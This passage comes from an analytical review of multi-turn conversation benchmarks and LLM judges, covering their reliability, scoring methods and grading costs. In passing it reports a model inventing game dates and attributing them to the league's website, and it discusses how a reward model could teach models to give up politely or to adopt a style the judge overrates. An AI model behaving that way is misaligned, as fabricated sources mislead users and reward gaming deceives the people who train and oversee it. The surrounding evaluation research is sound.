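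A likely reason is that the judge made the same mistakes as the models it was grading. A model that overlooks the allergy when writing a recipe for almond cake can also overlook it when grading one. The researchers suggest something similar, noting that every model they tested, including GPT-4o, their judge, passed less than half of the benchmark. This explanation is weaker now that the best models pass about four in five of the tests.

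The experiment also changed two things at once, since the better judge had a specific question and no conversation history to distract it. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues do not report testing a judge with both the question and the history, which would have separated the two effects. The question probably accounts for most of the improvement, because 1,230 words is not much for a language model to read.

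Written questions should also make raters agree more often, because they check something specific instead of giving a general impression. For example, two people who disagree about whether a dessert recipe is good can still agree on whether it contains walnuts.

But agreement about the answer does not show that the question was good. If the annotator misread the conversation when writing the question, a human grader and an LLM judge who both follow it will agree on the wrong verdict. A question can also be ambiguous. For instance, two careful graders of the dessert recipes might disagree about whether one containing coconut passes.

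Ambiguity was fairly common in MultiChallenge. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that Scale reviewed the whole benchmark and revised 54 tasks, about a fifth, even though each had already passed two layers of review. The revisions tightened the questions and removed cases where several responses could plausibly count as correct. Scale also switched to a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and agreement between the judge and human raters rose by more than five percentage points.

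Gupta and Siegel do not say what level it rose from. If the starting level was still 94%, the new level would be about 99% or higher, but the starting level may have been lower on newer models' responses. The annotators wrote their questions after seeing how six particular models had failed, so the questions probably fitted those failures especially well. A later model might make a mistake that none of the questions cover.

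### Scores then and now

When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, with human raters passing 41.4% of its responses. (The main text gives 38.3% in one place, but the abstract and results table both give 41.4%.) OpenAI's o1-preview scored 37.2% and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Developers soon adopted the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it listed the benchmark among "industry standard measures" and described it as a measure of instruction following, although only a quarter of the conversations are in its instruction-retention category.

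By March 2026 the top score was 65.67%, from Gemini 3 Pro, with two OpenAI models less than 2.5 points behind. Scale Labs, the company's research site, now lists a top score of 81.95%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. That is above the 66% that Gupta and Siegel had speculated might be a soft ceiling for the methods of the time. The new score can't be much older than September 29, 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported the model's release in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*.

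Google's Gemini 4 Argon follows with 78.70%. The margins of error are 4.16 and 5.30 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. Under the rule on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, so these two would share first place.

Scores from before and after February 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Scale changed the judge and the 54 tasks at that point, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one from 41% to 82%. Progress has been uneven. In March 2026 the best score for inference memory, such as remembering a user's allergy, was 81.96%, while the best for versioned editing, such as going back to an earlier draft, was 57.50%.

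### The tests came from six models' mistakes

The original scores were low partly because conversations were included only if at least three of the six models failed them. The models' average score therefore could not exceed 50%, however rare such failures are in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 41% means that it failed most of a set of difficult conversations, not that it fails most conversations in general.

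The selection also distorted comparisons with other models. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 16.85% from the LLM judge, while GPT-4o scored 12.9%. On versioned editing, the small model passed 15 of 41 conversations and GPT-4o passed six. This is probably because conversations were chosen for the benchmark partly on the basis of GPT-4o's failures, while the small model's failures played no part in the choice. The small model is unlikely to have been better at revising documents.

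Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge this bias but point out that all the open models they tested still scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, despite the advantage. They also expect comparisons among future models to be fair. This is reasonable for models that had no part in the selection, although a successor to one of the six could share some of its weaknesses.

The researchers also left out any conversation whose question the language-model judges of the time could not answer reliably. They kept these examples private and plan to release them when judges improve. This protects the accuracy of the scores, but it limits the benchmark to failures that are easy to recognise once someone has pointed to them. For example, a judge can easily check whether a response contains nuts, but it might not be able to tell whether a rewritten contract has kept the meaning of an earlier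 version.

Finally, each conversation receives only a single pass or fail verdict, which makes strange results hard to explain. On one version of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02% without extended reasoning and 37.15% with reasoning at the maximum setting. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the reasoning made the model's answers worse, the answers were cut short, or something else went wrong in the test.

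### Several criteria for each response

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to spoken conversation and replaced the single question with a list of criteria. The benchmark has 452 conversations and 1,712 criteria, nearly four per conversation. Forty-seven people recorded about 15 hours of speech from rough plans rather than scripts, so the recordings contain hesitations, background noise and changes of mind.

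Three of the original categories remain in modified form. In inference memory, the model sometimes has to remember a sound, such as heavy rain in the background of an early message, which should affect a later suggestion about what to wear. Self-coherence now covers only unjustified contradictions, and the researchers excluded contrived attempts to trick the model. A new category, voice editing, replaces versioned editing and tests whether a model can follow speakers who correct themselves, for example by asking for four yuccas and then changing the number to six.

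A response passes only if it meets every criterion. The researchers also report the average share of criteria that each model met. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the time, met 82.54% of the criteria on average but passed only 54.65% of the conversations. Most of its responses were nearly right, which a single yes/no question would not have shown. Scale Labs now lists a top score of 60.40% for models that answer in text and 48.45% for models that answer in speech, so answering in speech is still much harder.

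To check the judging, human annotators graded responses against the same criteria, giving 1,712 graded observations. Six LLM judges were compared with the annotators, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4-mini. These values are much higher than in most of the studies of human ratings, where even trained people often fell below 0.5, but the annotators here were given the criteria. The result shows that an LLM judge can apply a criterion as a person does, but leaves open whether the criteria include everything that matters.

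The kappa also covers only single criteria, while the benchmark's main score depends on all of them at once. The researchers put the judge's agreement with people at 93% per criterion. If its errors were independent, it would match people on all four criteria of a typical conversation only about 75% of the time (0.93⁴). The final verdicts would agree more often, because an error on one criterion doesn't change the verdict if the response has already failed another. Still, agreement on whole responses could be noticeably lower than the published figure.

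Rubrics can also favour long responses, because a wordy model has more chances to include what the rubric requires and most rubrics have no criterion against rambling. Gosai and colleagues tried to control for this with criteria that forbid certain content, such as any mention of leather products. Models with longer responses still met more of the criteria. The researchers read a sample of responses from the Gemini models, found no sign that length itself was earning points, and concluded that these models were better at following the conversation, but they did not run a controlled test. In the dinner example, the four paragraphs on kitchen knives would not lower the model's score unless the rubric's writer had thought to forbid them.

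Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these collections, with 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Of the prompts, 736 test whether a model follows instructions from earlier in a conversation, and these average 7.7 turns and six criteria. Another 507 test whether it follows a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer gives before the conversation starts. These average 11.2 turns and nearly ten criteria. The remaining 402 are single requests with at least six instructions each.

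People wrote all the prompts and rubrics, without machine drafts. For the multi-turn dialogues, an expert chatted with a language model and then gave it instructions in a final message. The researchers kept the prompt only if the model's last response broke an instruction, so this benchmark also consists of prompts that a model is known to have failed. The same expert wrote the rubric, so it is less likely to misrepresent what the user wanted.

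A rubric from the same project shows how the author turns the conversation into criteria. The user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, and has asked the model to replace two hikes from its previous response. The rubric names the Bell Mountain Wilderness Loop and the Devil's Den Trail instead of referring to "the two hikes the user rejected". As with the nuts, a judge can check the response without working out what the user was referring to.

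When He and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5 had the best average score, 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of the single requests but 73.9% of the dialogues with instructions from earlier turns. Some of this gap could come from differences in the rubrics or from how the experts chose the prompts, but the gap appeared in every model tested.

The judge for AdvancedIF, o3-mini, was less reliable than the best judge for Audio MultiChallenge. It had an F1 score of 0.723 on a separate set of examples that people had graded, while the Audio MultiChallenge judge scored 0.937 on a version of the same measure. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, and 1 is perfect. The two scores come from different responses and perhaps slightly different calculations. Even so, writing a rubric for each conversation evidently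 does not guarantee a reliable judge. Many criteria in AdvancedIF concern exact formatting, such as whether a heading is bold, italic and underlined, and these may be harder to judge than a question about one fact.

### Earlier turns go unscored

All three benchmarks score only the last response. *ComplexIF* (2026) does the same, and notes that this makes a criterion such as "throughout the conversation, the model does X" impossible to decide. A model that suggested an unsuitable film halfway through the conversation and a suitable one at the end would pass.

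MultiChallenge also uses fixed histories, which *One Battle After Another* (2025) criticises for leaving out a model's influence on the rest of the conversation. Gosai and colleagues chose fixed histories deliberately, because a model that answered every recorded message in turn could have drifted from the original conversation. A later message might then have referred to something the model never said, and the criteria would no longer have made sense.

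Their results also reveal a disadvantage of fixed histories. Reviewers had checked the earlier assistant responses for errors, so a model taking the test could see several examples of how to follow the user's instructions. The researchers think these examples may be why instruction retention stayed level or improved in longer recordings. In real use, a model that broke an instruction early on would have its own bad example to copy instead.

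The conversations may also be too short to test memory properly. Neither MultiChallenge nor Audio MultiChallenge found that scores fell as the number of turns rose. But when Gosai and colleagues measured length by the duration of the user's speech, the average pass rate for self-coherence fell from 33.3% for recordings of up to a minute to 20.0% for those of three to five minutes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) lengthens its conversations by inserting between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns, such as small talk and unrelated tasks. These turns must not change the correct final answer, so the same criteria still apply. The benchmark scores only the final state of the conversation.

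Scoring more turns does not always give better results. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in a crisis, compared two ways of applying its rubrics. The judge's kappa with clinicians was 0.810 when it scored only the last response, but 0.612 when it gave credit for meeting a criterion at any point in the conversation. The researchers caution that this does not prove the last turn is the right one to score. They had told the clinicians to grade the last turn, so a judge that did the same was bound to have an advantage.

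The researchers also asked clinicians to label every turn, to find out where in a conversation the models got worse. Agreement between the clinicians was about 0.03, barely above chance, compared with 0.64 when they applied the rubrics to the last turn of the same conversations. The researchers withdrew the analysis because the labels were too unreliable.

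## Tests of language models as judges of whole conversations

Without a rubric, an LLM judge has to work out what a good response needs. On MultiChallenge, such a judge agreed with people on 37% of responses, compared with 94% when it had a question written for each conversation. Four benchmarks from 2026 show that judges can do much better than 37% without such questions, but the results vary widely depending on what the researchers ask.

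*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge the narrowest task, which was to decide what type of response a model had given, such as an answer or an apology. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), the judge assessed whether an assistant with online tools had met the user's request and how good the conversation was. The judge in *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) rated coding agents' conversations with a simulated user. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants scientific requests with missing or contradictory details and used a judge to check how they handled the gaps and contradictions.

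| Study | Question for the judge | Human labels | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Is this an acceptable type of response? | 60 responses, one annotator | 0.90 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Did the assistant fully meet the request? | number not given | 0.68 |
| Gholami and colleagues | How good was the conversation on five aspects? | number not given | 0.53 (weighted) |
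| King and Flanigan | How natural was the agent? | 360 conversations | 0.70 (weighted) |
| King and Flanigan | How coherent was the agent? | 360 conversations | 0.51 (weighted) |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Does the final result settle every planted problem? | 80 conversations, one expert | 0.64 |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Did the assistant stay consistent with what the user had said? | 80 conversations, one expert | 0.20 |

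The weighted figures use a version of kappa for scales that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a three-point scale, a one-point difference counts a quarter as much as a two-point difference. Because small disagreements lower the score only slightly, these figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

### Recognising the type of a response

NC-Bench has 720 short conversations, each ending with a message from the user. In one, the user asks about one of Wittgenstein's ideas, gets an explanation and says "Got it." The model passes if it acknowledges this and fails if it carries on explaining. The judge picks a label for the response from a list, and a fixed rule turns the label into a pass or a fail.

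One annotator labelled 60 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge agreed on pass or fail for 57 of them (95%). With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%, but a second judge from another company agreed with the annotator just as often. Agreement on the exact label was lower, at 78% (kappa = 0.75). Many of those disagreements didn't change whether a response passed, because several labels can count as a pass. For example, if a user asks what the model meant, it can pass by rephrasing, defining a term or giving an example.

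This is good evidence that a language model can classify responses. The test was narrow, but it showed that when users asked the seven models to repeat themselves, the models did so only 21% of the time and usually rephrased instead.

But the judge has very little to work out. When Ana asks for a dessert, a recipe for almond cake would pass because it is an answer. Moore and colleagues deliberately measure only the form of a response and leave its content to other benchmarks. They also note that testing a single response can't detect a conversation's gradual drift off topic.

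### Successful conversations and good ones

Each of the 2,620 problems in ToolTurns leads to a conversation in which a simulated user makes three requests. The user starts vaguely, for instance by asking when the big game is, and the assistant has to find out that this means a Lakers game in October. The judge, an open model from OpenAI, decides whether the assistant met each request and rates the whole conversation on consistency (whether the assistant's claims agree with the results from its tools), relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

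The judge agreed with people more on success (0.68) than on quality (0.53). Gholami and colleagues don't report how many conversations or raters these figures are based on, so it is hard to say how precise they are.

The two scores also ranked the nine tested models very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score but the second-lowest success rate. In one conversation, the user wanted to know the features of a Samsung phone, but the tool's list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini asked which brand the user wanted, looked at the list and gave up. It scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 said that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It scored 0.60 for quality and passed all three. Training a model on the quality score could therefore teach it to give up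 on requests, as long as it does so politely.

The success score is also flawed because the judge sees only the part of the conversation that deals with the current request. In one case, a user asked for the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. A tool returned an empty list, so the assistant repeated the balances that another tool had returned during the previous request. The judge wrongly concluded that the assistant had fabricated them, though the answer may still have been wrong, since the tools contradicted each other. The judge prompts reproduced in *SKG-Eval* have the same flaw because they show only the latest exchange.

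This may distort the main finding, that all nine models did worse on follow-up requests than on the first one. Allegations of unsupported content appear in the judge's explanations for 16.5% of failed follow-ups, compared with 7.3% of failed first requests. Some of these allegations may be due to the missing history. Gholami and colleagues say they don't know how much of the decline this explains.

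The judge also treats honest and dishonest failures alike. When asked about the Lakers game, Claude Opus 4.8 found a date but said it could not confirm the starting time. The judge failed it because the user had wanted both. Another model, GPT-OSS, invented three dates, attributed them to the league's website and also failed. Giving both the same score is defensible in a benchmark that measures whether users get what they need. As a training reward, however, it does not favour admitting that information is missing over making it up, and an invention that the judge overlooks would score higher.

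A separate judge in the same study, GPT-4o-mini, rated the simulated users, and its scores are also hard to trust. It gave almost identical ratings to users played by two different models, although one mentioned specific names and items only half as often as the other. According to the researchers, a user who never says anything specific can't be marked down for getting details wrong. The judge also rated simulated users as more realistic (0.77) than the users in dialogues written by people (0.61). The human dialogues were often shorter and involved a different assistant, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a judge of realism should probably not prefer the simulations by so much.

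### Ranking systems and judging single conversations

In Dialogue-SWEBench, a coding agent has to fix a real software problem. The opening message is vague, and the agent can get the missing details only by asking the simulated user. King and Flanigan combined four language models with three agent designs to make 12 systems, and human annotators rated 30 conversations from each. For coherence, an agent scores 3 if each of its turns follows from the conversation and its turns together lead towards a solution, 2 if only one of these is true, and 1 if neither is.

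The judge was fairly good at ranking the systems by coherence, although its weighted kappa was only 0.51. The 12 systems form 66 pairs, and human coherence ratings differed significantly in 51 of them. The judge preferred the same system as the human raters in 43 of those 51 pairs (84.3%). For naturalness, it agreed with them in all 42 pairs where the human ratings differed significantly.

Leaving out the close pairs makes the task easier. People gave the highest coherence ratings to GPT-5-mini with the researchers' own agent design, but the judge rated that system no higher than the others built on the same model. A developer relying on the judge to choose the most coherent system could therefore have picked the wrong one.

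A judge can be unreliable on single conversations and still rank systems well. Suppose system A does well in 70% of conversations and system B in 50%, and the judge reaches the wrong verdict at random in 20% of cases. It will pass about 62% of A's conversations (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 50% of B's. Its kappa with the correct verdicts is 0.56 for A and 0.60 for B. With 30 conversations from each system, A has the higher pass rate about 79% of the time, and with 500 it practically always does.

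This works only because the errors are random. Suppose the judge is biased towards B's confident style and passes half of B's bad conversations. It will then pass 65% of B's conversations (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) and wrongly rank B above A, and adding more conversations will make that wrong result more certain.

Training relies on individual verdicts. A common method is to have a model write several responses to the same conversation and reinforce those that score above the average. If one of two responses is good and the other is bad, a judge that errs at random on 20% of responses scores the good one higher 64% of the time, scores them equally 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time. The model still improves on average, but more slowly. A bias does more damage, because the model can raise its reward by adopting the style that the judge overrates.

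High accuracy at ranking systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge would work well as a reward. Such a judge can detect large differences between systems, but training depends on smaller differences between responses from the same system.

### False alarms about consistency

The low kappa for consistency in SciConvBench matters most here because consistency is one of the main things a judge of conversations should be able to check. The benchmark has 1,142 requests for scientific calculations and simulations, each with missing or contradictory details. In one, the user asks for steady heat flow but supplies an equation for heat that changes over time. The assistant can ask questions before it writes a final specification, and it should raise the problem instead of silently choosing one version.

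The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a list of the problems planted in each request, so it falls somewhere between a judge with general criteria and one with a rubric. An expert rated 80 conversations using the same list, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge and the expert agreed fairly well where the list was directly relevant. Kappa was 0.64 on whether the final specification settled every planted problem, and their estimates of how many planted problems the assistant had raised correlated at 0.95.

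The list doesn't help with consistency, because it can't include contradictions that the assistant introduces during the conversation. On consistency, the judge and the expert agreed in 83.8% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.20. Somasekharan and colleagues don't publish the underlying counts, but the percentages and kappas for this judge and two others they tested are possible only if the expert found two of the 80 conversations inconsistent.

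| Judge | Conversations marked inconsistent | Also marked by the expert | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 2 | 83.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 2 | 68.8% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 2 | 85.0% | 0.22 |

All three judges flagged both of the conversations that the expert marked as inconsistent, so the low kappas come entirely from conversations that the judges marked as inconsistent and the expert did not. A judge that passed every conversation would have missed both cases but still agreed with the expert 97.5% of the time, more than any of the three did.

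If the expert was right, 13 of Gemini's 15 objections were mistaken. Most penalties for inconsistency in training would then go to consistent conversations. But the expert may have missed contradictions that the judges noticed, and we can't tell with only one human rater. Two cases are also far too few to show that the judges would catch most real inconsistencies.

The benchmark's main results depend instead on whether the assistant settled the planted problems openly, and on that question the judge had a kappa of 0.47. In one conversation where the ratings differed, the user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation to a hydraulic jump, a sudden rise in the level of flowing water. The equation assumes no energy is lost, but a jump loses a lot. The assistant pointed this out, and the user switched to a different equation. The expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the assistant credit for raising the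 problem. GPT-5.2 gave it none, apparently because the assistant's next question was about something else.

### Flaws that researchers plant on purpose

A test with planted flaws can avoid disputes about whether the human rater was right. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generate pairs of conversations about the same documents. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in a single turn, which belongs to one of seven types:

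- contradicting an earlier statement
- avoiding the question
- burying the answer in a disorganised response
- inventing an answer that the documents don't contain
- forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing to answer a question that the documents do answer

The judge must identify which conversation is better, which turn contains the flaw and what type of flaw it is. It gets credit only if all three answers are correct. A judge that guessed would pick the better conversation half the time, but in conversations of five turns it would get all three answers right only once in 70 attempts.

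The researchers generate the good and the flawed conversation in each pair separately. If they had inserted an error into a good conversation, the judge could have found it by looking for the only difference between the two. They also put the assistant under the same pressure in both. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the documents can't answer, but the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

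Another language model then checks that the flaw appears only in the intended turn and that the documents support every other factual claim. This task is easier than the judges' because the model is given the flaw's intended location.

Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges on conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. They treated each test as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations, and used the Bradley–Terry model to rate both the judges and the pairs. The best and worst judges were nearly 1,200 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, if the worst judge had an even chance of getting a pair right, the best would get it right more than 99% of the time. Several open models ranked above leading proprietary ones. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did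 not make it competitive with the best judges for its cost.

The researchers also use the ratings to find the hardest pairs, which they remove from the final benchmark. This is reasonable because a human audit and a separate training experiment both found unreliable labels among these pairs. But some of the pairs that most judges get wrong may be correctly labelled and simply difficult, and removing those makes judges look better than they are.

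A larger limitation is that one of the two conversations always has a flaw, and the judge has this information. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a judge would find fault with a good conversation, which was the main problem with consistency in SciConvBench. A judge that supplies rewards will score many conversations with no flaw, so a high rank in RankJudge doesn't guarantee that its rewards would be safe to train on.

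*MEDAL* tests judges on conversations in several languages. According to Tang and colleagues, language models generate the conversations, GPT-4.1 labels them, and people filter and curate the final benchmark. This saves a lot of human work, but GPT-4.1's labels may influence which conversations are included, and judges that label conversations similarly could have an advantage.

### Better judges and better ways to check them

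Some researchers have tried to improve the judge itself. *MELISSA* corrects for bias in a judge's scores. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. If a judge is always one point too harsh, comparing its scores with a small set of human ratings will reveal this, and adding a point to each score will fix it. But adding the same amount to every score can't help a judge that rates the worse of two responses higher.

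Another approach is to combine several judges. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* trains one small evaluator on the preferences of several larger models, so that a developer doesn't have to run all of them for every conversation. Combining judges helps cancel out mistakes that only one of them makes, but a model trained on their preferences will also learn the mistakes they share. In SciConvBench, a majority vote among the three judges would have removed false alarms raised by only one judge, but kept any that two or more raised about the same conversation.

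Researchers need a sound comparison with people to know whether any of this has worked, and the existing comparisons have several weaknesses. *Enjoy Your Talk* showed its annotators the judge's score, which could have drawn their ratings towards it and made the judge look more accurate. Hiding the score takes no extra work, and both Moore and colleagues and Somasekharan and colleagues did so.

The choice of conversations can also limit what a comparison shows. All 80 conversations that the expert rated for SciConvBench came from one assistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the main judge, so the results provide little evidence of how accurately it judges the other four assistants in the benchmark. The researchers also used a language model's verdicts to select roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. This gave the sample enough failures to be informative, but agreement rates in the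 sample may differ from those in the full benchmark.

The most common gap is the lack of a second human rater. Moore and colleagues used only one, as did Somasekharan and colleagues. King and Flanigan report how well the judge agreed with people but not how well people agreed with each other, and so do Gholami and colleagues. Without that figure, a middling result is hard to interpret. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, even a judge that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate with either of them at only 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Kappa has no equally simple formula, but unreliable human ratings limit it in a similar way.

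UPHELD's judge did far better on the items where the raters were unanimous. The 0.51 for coherence in Dialogue-SWEBench could therefore be close to the best possible result or well below what a second person would achieve. Having a second person rate even 100 of the 360 conversations would give a good indication of which.

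## What the scoring costs, and why training needs more than a benchmark

An evaluation costs money because someone has to write each test item once, and a person or a model has to grade every response. Paying a second person to rate 100 conversations is cheap compared with writing a good test. Most of the human time in a benchmark goes into writing, but training shifts the burden to grading.

### Writing the items

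Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that an annotator took 73.6 minutes on average to write a MultiChallenge item from a machine's draft, and 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch. For all 273 conversations, that comes to about 335 hours with drafts or 702 hours without. The true total may be higher, since the researchers don't say whether these times include the two layers of review.

Small differences between models take many items to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number. Suppose two models each pass about half the items, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. A single pass/fail result then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each model answers its own random sample of *n* items, the difference between their pass rates has a variance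 of (0.25 + 0.25) / *n*. To meet both requirements, the 5-point difference must be about 2.8 times the square root of that variance, which gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Writing 1,570 items from drafts would take about 1,930 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A separate sample for the second model would double that.

Fewer items are needed when both models answer the same ones, as they usually do. Some items are hard for every model, and comparing the two models item by item cancels out that shared difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually about half of what independent samples would give. The developer would then need about 785 items, or 960 hours of editing. By the same rule, MultiChallenge's 273 items are enough to reliably detect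 a gap of about 8.5 points between models that pass half the items, or about 7 points between models that pass 80%. The two current leaders are both near 80% and only 3.25 points apart. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

Having each model answer every item several times is a cheaper way to gain precision, because it adds grading but requires no new items. Miller calculates that, in a hypothetical test with 198 items, collecting ten answers per item instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In a real example from Wang, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 programming problems, which is weak evidence (the standard error is the typical size of chance variation). After averaging over five successive versions of each model, the difference was 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. Averaging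 removes only the randomness in a model's answers and can't correct for an unrepresentative set of items. Wang's examples also come mainly from mathematics and programming, so the benefit for conversations could be larger or smaller.

Test items cut from the same conversation are related, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller illustrates this with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,000 unrelated ones. Something similar probably applies to UPHELD, whose 9,203 turns come from 800 conversations.

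### A training run with 12,800 responses

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a small training run that shows how much grading reinforcement learning requires. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 single requests from AdvancedIF, using the rubrics that Meta's experts had written. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 requests. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checked each response against each criterion separately, and the response's rubric score was used as the reward.

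These settings imply 32 × 8 × 50 = 12,800 responses. Each response had an average of 7.44 criteria, so the judge had to give about 95,000 verdicts. They cost about $12 in total, or roughly 8,000 verdicts per dollar. The judge applied each rubric to about 40 responses, while a benchmark typically applies it once per model.

The gain from training was small. On 81 requests kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 steps, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. But the researchers chose that version of the model from ten because it scored highest on those same 81 requests, so the real gain was probably smaller. When they generated new responses and had another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

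After that, the model got worse. Its average score on the training requests was 0.774 in the first pass through the data, 0.825 in the third and 0.698 in the fifth. On the 81 other requests, it had fallen to 0.629 by step 45, well below its starting point. Unstable training is a more likely explanation than reward hacking, because the reward itself fell. More grading would not have fixed that. The run also didn't test whether rubric rewards improve conversations, because every prompt was a single request.

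The low price depended on short texts and a cheap judge. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used the same judge to check long research reports. Those 2,793 verdicts cost $18.48, about 50 times as much per verdict. At that rate, 95,000 verdicts would cost about $630, or about $3,800 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

Other training runs are also much larger. *RubricEM* (2026) describes training agents to research a question and write a report. Each batch of 32 questions required 32 calls to a judge to write rubrics and 256 calls to score the agents' work. The run lasted 1,432 steps, so if each step used one batch, it required about 367,000 scoring calls.

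### People and models as graders

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, compared the cost of human and automatic grading. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology each graded the same 48 answers to biology questions. GPT-4.1 graded the same material with the same rubrics.

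| Material | Time per person | Cost per person | Time for GPT-4.1 | Cost for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | 5 hours | $300 | 10 seconds | $0.19 |
| 48 biology answers | 4 hours | $240 | 16 seconds | $0.16 |

The model's essay scores were closer to the experts' scores than these graders' were, by about 3% of the scale, and on the biology answers the two were about equally accurate, with no clear difference. But there were only six graders, and none were experts. They were also well paid, at $60 an hour. At about $16 an hour, a typical rate for online crowd workers, grading would cost $80 for the essays and $64 for the biology answers, still about 400 times as much as the model. (The report's figure of 726 times for the essays does not match its dollar figures.) The comparison also leaves out the cost of the experts' grades, which were needed to measure the model's accuracy.

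The human graders took between 5 and 6.4 minutes per response. At five minutes each, grading the 12,800 responses from the *Autorubric* run would take about 1,070 hours and cost $64,000 at RAND's rate or $17,000 at the crowd workers' rate. Even at one minute each, it would take more than 200 hours. Grading the responses of all six original models on MultiChallenge would take about 137 hours at five minutes each, less than half the time it took to write the test.

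Human raters would also slow down training. A training step can't finish until its responses have scores, and one person would need 21 hours to score 256 responses. Model judges cause much shorter delays. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer, and apart from the time spent running the agent and its environment, most of its training time was spent waiting for the judge. The researchers reduced the wait by starting to judge each attempt before it had finished.

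Grading a whole rubric in one call can also save time and money. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion so that the judge's verdict on one doesn't influence its verdict on another. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate on the biology answers when it graded all the criteria together, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly less accurate, but both differences were within the margin of error. Grading each criterion separately may therefore take at least seven times as many calls without a clear benefit, at least with a strong judge.

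### Rubrics for conversations that never happened

Cheap grading makes it possible to score many conversations, but a score is useful only if the rubric fits the conversation. Human-written rubrics such as MultiChallenge's are written for a recorded conversation history. In live training, the model writes every reply itself, so the conversation may take a direction the annotator did not foresee.

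Suppose an annotator has read Ana's conversation and written the question "Does the timetable have the stew cooked on Friday?" If the model in training suggests roast chicken instead, a judge that follows the question will fail even a good timetable. The question "Is the recipe free of nuts?" depends on something Ana said, so it would still work, but only if she still asks for a dessert.

Many of MultiChallenge's questions would have the same problem. In 91 of its 273 conversations, the model has to return to an earlier draft or stay consistent with its own earlier advice, so the question often depends on text that a model wrote. The other 182 test whether the model remembers the user's instructions and personal details, and those questions would probably remain usable more often. This is an inference from how the questions work, not a measured failure rate.

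Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found further evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They studied conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

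That small average combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the models without the earlier replies succeeded in 51% of the 595 conversations that had originally failed, but failed in 15% of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded. Removing the replies helped most on tasks that involved calling software functions and hurt performance on tasks that involved writing code. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the original length, gave almost the same improvement, so the shorter history doesn't explain the effect.

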